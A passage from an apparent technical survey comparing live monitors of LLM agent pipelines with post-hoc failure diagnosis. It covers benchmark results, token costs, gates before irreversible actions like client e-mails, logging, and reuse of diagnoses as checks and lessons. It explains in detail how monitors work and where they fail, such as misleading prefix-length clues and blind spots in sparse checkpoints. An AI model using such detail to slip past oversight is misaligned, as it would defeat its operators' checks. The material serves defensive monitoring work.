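On SWE-Gym, the method with all features scored 0.808 after a quarter of the run and 0.814 after the full run. Taken at face value, these scores mean that a monitor can predict failure early almost as well as it can at the end.

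But the length of each prefix reveals the length of the whole run, since a quarter of a 40-step run is 10 steps and a quarter of an 80-step run is 20. Failed SWE-Gym runs tend to be shorter, so prefix length is a strong clue to whether a run failed. A live monitor doesn't have this clue, because after 10 steps the run could continue for another 30 or another 70. Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that a good score at 25% doesn't mean a monitor would raise an alarm at a usable time. Cutting every run after the same number of steps would remove the clue.

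Information about dependencies also adds little once the effect of run length is modeled with a flexible curve. On SWE-Gym, it added 0.005 to the score after a quarter of the run, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.020, and nothing after the whole run. When length was modeled with a straight line, it added 0.101 and 0.147. A straight line can only show failure becoming steadily more or less likely as runs get longer, while a curve can also show, for example, that very short runs are much riskier than all others. Most of the apparent benefit of dependency information therefore came from a better estimate of the effect of length.

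The $\tau$-bench results give a little more support to after-the-fact detection. Adding dependencies to the flexible curve did not improve its score after a quarter of the run, but raised it by 0.045 after the full run, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.082. Even with the full run, no method reached 0.70, the level the researchers had set for a useful warning.

Run length isn't a dependable signal across pipelines either. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service experiments, failed runs were longer than successful ones on airline tasks but slightly shorter on retail tasks. A monitor trained on the airline runs to flag long runs as failures would have done slightly worse than chance on the retail runs.

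Zhao and colleagues compared live and after-the-fact detection on teams of agents, using methods that read the text. Ten LLMs looked for the decisive error in the 126 short runs of Who&When, once with the whole log and once with a growing prefix of it.

| Model | Step accuracy, whole log | Step accuracy, growing prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.1% | 38.9% |
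| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| Gemini | 35.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.9% | 25.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 20.6% | 23.0% |
| Mistral-Small | 13.5% | 19.0% |
| Nova-Micro | 12.7% | 16.7% |

The seven more accurate models did better with the whole log, and the other three did better with the prefix. On AgentHallu, all three models that Liu and colleagues compared did better step by step. Weak models may lose track of a long log, while stronger ones can use the later steps to work out which mistake mattered. The whole-log prompt also showed up to 1,500 characters of each step, compared with 1,200 in the prefix prompt, which favours the whole log.

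Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's advantage of 5.6 points runs from −4 to 15, and only Llama-3.3-70B's interval clearly excludes zero. Repeating the same test also changes some answers. Claude Opus 5 was 45.2% accurate in both of two runs with the same prompt, but it named a different step in 9 of the 126 trajectories.

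## Choosing and combining the two for a given pipeline

On the same short runs, the stronger models identified the decisive error only a few percentage points more often when given the whole log than when given a growing prefix of it. Accuracy therefore rarely determines whether an operator should check for errors during the run or afterwards. The choice depends more on the pipeline, above all on whether it takes irreversible actions.

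### Five questions about the pipeline

1. Which actions can nobody undo? Each one needs a gate, because a diagnosis would come too late. If there are none, a monitor can only save time and tokens.
2. How long can the pipeline wait at a gate? A program needs milliseconds, an LLM needs seconds, and a person may need an hour.
3. What share of runs fails? By the net-effect formula for interventions, acting on alarms hurts when few runs fail, unless almost none of the alarms are false. A 50-task pilot gives a first estimate.
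4. Does anyone learn the truth later, and for which runs? Post-hoc attribution needs runs that someone knows have failed. If nobody finds out, the operator has to check a random sample.
5. Can the operator restore an earlier state? If so, the agents can roll back during a run, and an investigator can replay it afterwards. If not, a diagnosis remains an untested prediction.

The first question also applies to writing to a memory that later runs will read, since this can carry a hallucination into those runs. AWS's guidance page *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* gives no measurements, but it recommends checking each output against its sources before it enters shared memory. If an agent turns out to have hallucinated, the page advises the operator to flag everything the agent stored in that session and notify the other agents.

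### Two contrasting pipelines

We compare the revenue pipeline with a research pipeline in which agents search and write a report overnight and a person checks it in the morning. The failure rates and delays are assumptions.

| | Revenue pipeline | Research pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Actions nobody can undo | The e-mail | None, if the agents only read and write drafts |
| Tolerable delay | Ten minutes | Hours |
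| Share of runs that fail | 10% | 50% |
| Truth known later | Only if the client notices | For the claims that the person checks |
| State can be restored | Until the e-mail goes out | Yes, apart from web pages that have changed |

The revenue pipeline needs a live check with almost no false alarms. Dubey describes a suitable program, which requires every amount of money an agent states to appear in a tool result or follow from tool results by arithmetic. It raised no false alarms on 25 sound runs. The 400 million doesn't appear in any tool result, so the program could stop the summary at step 3 and send the search agent back to the end of step 2. But it caught only about half of the 11 cases in which Dubey provoked agents into inventing input figures. A version with loose rules for arithmetic might also accept 400 million as ten times 40 million.

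A gate before step 6 can then recompute the market share and hold the e-mail for a person to review if the numbers don't match. Afterwards, the operator can diagnose complaints, but a client is much more likely to question a share of 40% than one of 4.4%, so someone should also compare a random sample of sent e-mails with the annual reports.

In the research pipeline, a person already decides which claims to accept. A monitor could still restart bad runs overnight, but most of the effort should go into the work after the run. Once the person marks a claim as wrong, an LLM can look for where the error began, and the agents can retry from that point. The report should show the supporting passage next to each claim, because without it the person can judge only whether the claim is plausible.

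### Diagnosis followed by a supervised rerun

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, tested a combination that would suit the research pipeline. A single agent handled 261 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and banking, and failed 123 of them. It then had up to three more attempts at each failed task, with different kinds of help:

| Help on each new attempt | Failures repaired |
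|---|---|
| None | 53 (43%) |
| The evaluator's verdict on the outcome | 48 (39%) |
| The agent's own reflection on the failed run | 55 (45%) |
| A diagnosis of the failed run | 74 (60%) |
| A diagnosis, plus corrections during the new run | 85 (69%) |

Retrying with a diagnosis repaired 21 more failures than retrying without one, and adding live supervision repaired another 11. Supervision helped because, without it, the agent gradually stopped following the guidance from the diagnosis. In 173 unsupervised reruns, 99% complied at first, 71% still did at step 5, and fewer than half did after step 13.

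Live corrections repaired 16 tasks that the diagnosis alone had not, but failed to repair 5 that the diagnosis alone had. On banking tasks, the system intervened about 11 times per task in the 13 it gained and 29 times per task in the 3 it lost. Frequent interruptions may have confused the agent, or harder runs may have triggered more of them.

These include failures of every kind. The simulator could reset each task before the next attempt, but a company can't reset a task once it has e-mailed the client.

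### What reading costs

Suppose a run has 20 steps of 500 tokens each. Reading the finished trajectory once takes $20\times500=10{,}000$ tokens. Reading every prefix takes

$$500\times(1+2+\dots+20)=500\times210=105{,}000$$

If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, monitoring all of them takes 105 million tokens, while reading the 100 known failures once takes 1 million. Monitoring uses 105 times as many tokens because it repeatedly rereads the early steps, a factor of 10.5, and also reads the 900 successful runs, a factor of 10.

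An operator can reduce the cost of monitoring considerably:

| What the LLM reads | Tokens per run | Total for 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every prefix | 105,000 | 105 million |
| The latest five steps, after every step | 45,000 | 45 million |
| The prefix, after every fifth step | 25,000 | 25 million |
| Every prefix, with caching | equivalent to 19,500 | equivalent to 19.5 million |
| The whole run once, before the last action | 10,000 | 10 million |
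| The whole run once, known failures only | 10,000 | 1 million |

With caching, the provider keeps the processed form of text the model has already read, so each call processes only the new step. Of the 105,000 tokens, 10,000 are new and 95,000 come from the cache. The table assumes cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Caching works only if the start of the input stays the same, so a monitor that rewrites its summary of the earlier steps on every call loses most of the benefit.

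Sparse checkpoints let an error spread further. With a check after every fifth step, agents can build on a false claim for up to four more steps. A checker that reads only recent steps can miss the evidence, for example if the annual report appeared eight steps earlier.

The monitor in *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reads the five most recent steps. It raised total token use to 1.54 times the agent's own, compared with 2.44 times for AgentForesight's method. The 2.44 figure is close to the calculated value. A single agent also rereads its earlier steps before each new one, so a monitor that reads every prefix roughly doubles the total. In a team where each agent sees only some of the messages, the agents read less, so the monitor accounts for a larger share of total token use.

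Small monitors lower the price per token or avoid LLM calls. Dubey's statistical monitor takes less than a millisecond per step, but it must be recalibrated for each pipeline. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of sound runs.

A lightweight monitor can also trigger calls to an LLM judge. In Dubey's simulation, this cut judge calls to 6% but achieved only 43% of the detection of a judge that reads every step.

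The 1 million tokens for diagnosis don't include the work of finding the failures. If nobody knows which runs failed, an LLM has to read all 1,000 once, which takes 10 million tokens, and its verdicts may be poor. A person who needs ten minutes per run would take 167 hours to check them all. Checking a random 100 would take 17 hours and find about ten failures.

Qi and colleagues report that TRAJDEBUG, their method for locating decisive errors, used 40 times as many tokens as a single prompt. Taking a majority vote over 40 separate readings used the same number of tokens but achieved a little under half of TRAJDEBUG's gain in step accuracy. At 40 times the tokens of a single reading, diagnosing the 100 failures would take 40 million tokens, more than checking every run at every fifth step.

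Tokens will often cost less than false alarms and delays. At an assumed price of €1 per million tokens, having the monitor read every prefix costs €105 per 1,000 runs. If it catches 70 of the 100 failures in those runs, that is €1.50 per failure caught. For a pipeline that writes to clients, false alarms and delays probably cost more than this.

### What to record during the run

An investigator can't recover most of this information later:

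| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Each source as the agent received it, with its address and the time | The web page or file may have changed since |
| Every tool call with its full result, including error messages | Showing whether a figure came from a tool or from an agent |
| Which agent received which message, and each agent's exact input | Showing whether the analyst could see the annual report |
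| Model version, instructions and settings | Making sure that a replay tests the same agents |
| Snapshots of files, databases, memory and random-number generators | Restarting from an earlier step |
| Alarms, interventions and the final outcome | Telling a run that recovered by itself from one that had help |

AgentTether collects much of this without changes to the agent's code by wrapping the functions that call the LLM and saving each complete request and response. AWS recommends logging every model call and grouping the logs by session, task and operation, so that an investigator can work back from a bad session to the operation where the false claim began. AWS also describes a memory service that marks outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them, which preserves the path a false claim took.

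Message text takes up little space. At about four characters per token, 1,000 runs of 10,000 tokens each take up about 40 megabytes if the system stores each message once. Snapshots can be far larger, so it makes sense to take them only before actions that change something. Dubey could rebuild the conversation at any step from the saved trace and its random seed, but those runs had no live databases to restore.

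### From diagnosis to new checks and training data

If several diagnoses show that the search agent misquotes reports, the operator can add a program that compares the agent's figures with the source. Dubey wrote checks this way after inspecting failed runs. On those runs, the checks on totals caught 60% of failures. On 120 new runs, the same checks caught 54% of failures and raised no false alarms on 64 sound runs, so most of the benefit carried over, at least to similar tasks.

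A diagnosis can also supply the labelled step needed to train a monitor like AgentForesight-7B. But that monitor's dataset had 1,114 failed runs, so an operator with a few dozen diagnoses will probably benefit more from adding a new check.

*EAGER* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead compares new steps with past failures. Experts confirm each diagnosis, and the system stores an embedding of the faulty reasoning. If an agent finishes a step whose embedding is similar to a stored one, the system raises an alarm and makes the agent reconsider. The study covers three multi-agent systems and failures of every kind. In each system, three types of failure accounted for every case, which suggests that past diagnoses can be useful again. But the published percentages are consistent with samples of only 29, 19 and 39 failures, and a type as broad as "incorrect code" is bound to recur.

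EAGER detected failures with an F1 score between 74% and 86%, and each check took about five seconds. The study doesn't compare these scores with those of a monitor that has no stored failures. In one of the systems, the share of tasks where the top-ranked answer was right rose from 28.5% to 30.2%. As with LumiMAS, the extra zero would barely change the embedding, so a stored example of the wrong summary could trigger alarms on the right one.

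### Lessons from past failures

The simplest way to use a diagnosis is to turn it into written advice. Qi and colleagues tested this with TRAJDEBUG in two experiments on single agents, which handled airline and retail requests or fixed software bugs.

In the repair experiment, the agent retried the 57 tasks it had failed. It solved 28 with advice from TRAJDEBUG's diagnosis of the failed run, 24 with advice from a single LLM reading, and 20 with advice from a general reflection. When Qi and colleagues put the advice from both kinds of diagnosis into the same format, the agent solved 23 with TRAJDEBUG and 17 with the single reading, so choosing the step more carefully probably helped. They didn't test a plain rerun. In AgentTether's tests on similar tasks, up to three plain reruns repaired 43% of failures, so luck may account for a good part of the 28.

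The memory experiment tested whether lessons carry over to new tasks:

1. The agent attempted a third of the tasks in each of the three sets.
2. TRAJDEBUG diagnosed the failures and wrote advice for each.
3. The researchers put all the advice for a set into the agent's instructions.
4. The agent attempted the other two thirds, which had played no part in writing the advice.

| Tasks | Held-out tasks | Solved without memory | Solved with TRAJDEBUG's memory |
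|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 33 | 26 (78.8%) | 28 (84.8%) |
| Retail | 76 | 64 (84.2%) | 69 (90.8%) |
| Software bugs | 67 | 48 (71.6%) | 51 (76.1%) |

The published percentages work out to a total of 10 more solved tasks out of 176 with the memory, compared with 2 more for advice from a single reading and 2 more for general reflection. If both experiments used the same initial runs, the three memories contained lessons from only 4, 6 and 9 failures, so a gain of 10 tasks would be impressive.

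It could also be partly luck. Qi and colleagues don't report how many tasks changed in each direction. If 20 tasks went from failure to success and 10 went the other way, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 10% of the time.

Ji and colleagues found that such lessons help more when an agent sees them only after a problem is detected. Their system, Sentry, monitors a single agent for problems such as loops or claims that its observations don't support. When it detects one, it retrieves up to five matching lessons from earlier recoveries. The researchers collected lessons on 50 tasks and tested them on 50 others, with no further learning. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the average reward rose from 0.251 without lessons to 0.364 with them. When the agent also had all the lessons in its context from the start, the reward was only 0.296, which removed more than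 half of the gain. On a set of website tasks, the same change removed a little under half.

A likely reason is that advice for one problem can mislead an agent that doesn't have that problem. In one run, an agent with lessons about comparing products found a suitable item but kept comparing and never bought it. Qi and colleagues put all their advice into the instructions and still saw a gain, but their lists were short and their agent used a stronger model. A growing collection of advice will probably need some kind of selection.

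Ji and colleagues also compared a run with Sentry's guidance to one without it from each of 200 starting points. The guided run scored higher in 74 cases, the same in 101 and lower in 25. The guidance helped on average but made about one run in eight worse.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

Suppose an LLM regularly blames the analyst at step 4 for the wrong market share. A monitor trained on those labels is taught to let the run continue after step 3, although the extra zero is already there, and to raise an alarm at step 4, where the division is correct. It would miss the false summary and might interrupt other correct calculations, yet it could still score well on a test labeled by the same LLM. Anyone acting on this diagnosis would have the analyst check its division and leave the search agent unchanged.

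Labels that consistently name the most visible symptom do more damage than occasional random errors, because more data doesn't average out the bias.

An operator can check a random sample of diagnoses by replay before using the rest. If a diagnosis wrongly labels step 4 as the origin, the replay would expose the mistake, because a correct division there still gives 40%, whereas correcting the summary at step 3 gives 4%. The replay must change only the division. If the analyst also reopened the annual report at step 4, the answer would be corrected there and the wrong label would seem right.

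Lessons also need checking before they are stored. Sentry normally keeps a lesson only if the agent has visibly recovered. When Ji and colleagues removed this condition, the average reward on WebShop fell from 0.468 to 0.343.

A held-out trial shows whether the new monitor or advice improves results, even where replay isn't possible. The operator assigns new tasks at random to the old and the new version and compares success rates and false alarms. Each version needs about 900 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 80% to 85%. Giving a third group of tasks unrelated advice would show whether the advice's content matters. When Ji and colleagues retrieved lessons at random instead of by matching the problem, performance fell by about 29%.

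A monitor that interrupts runs also changes the data for its next version. The failures it prevents no longer appear in the complaints, and nobody knows whether an interrupted run would have succeeded. To find out, the operator can let a random sample of flagged runs continue with a mail tool that records the e-mail without sending it, then check what the client would have received.
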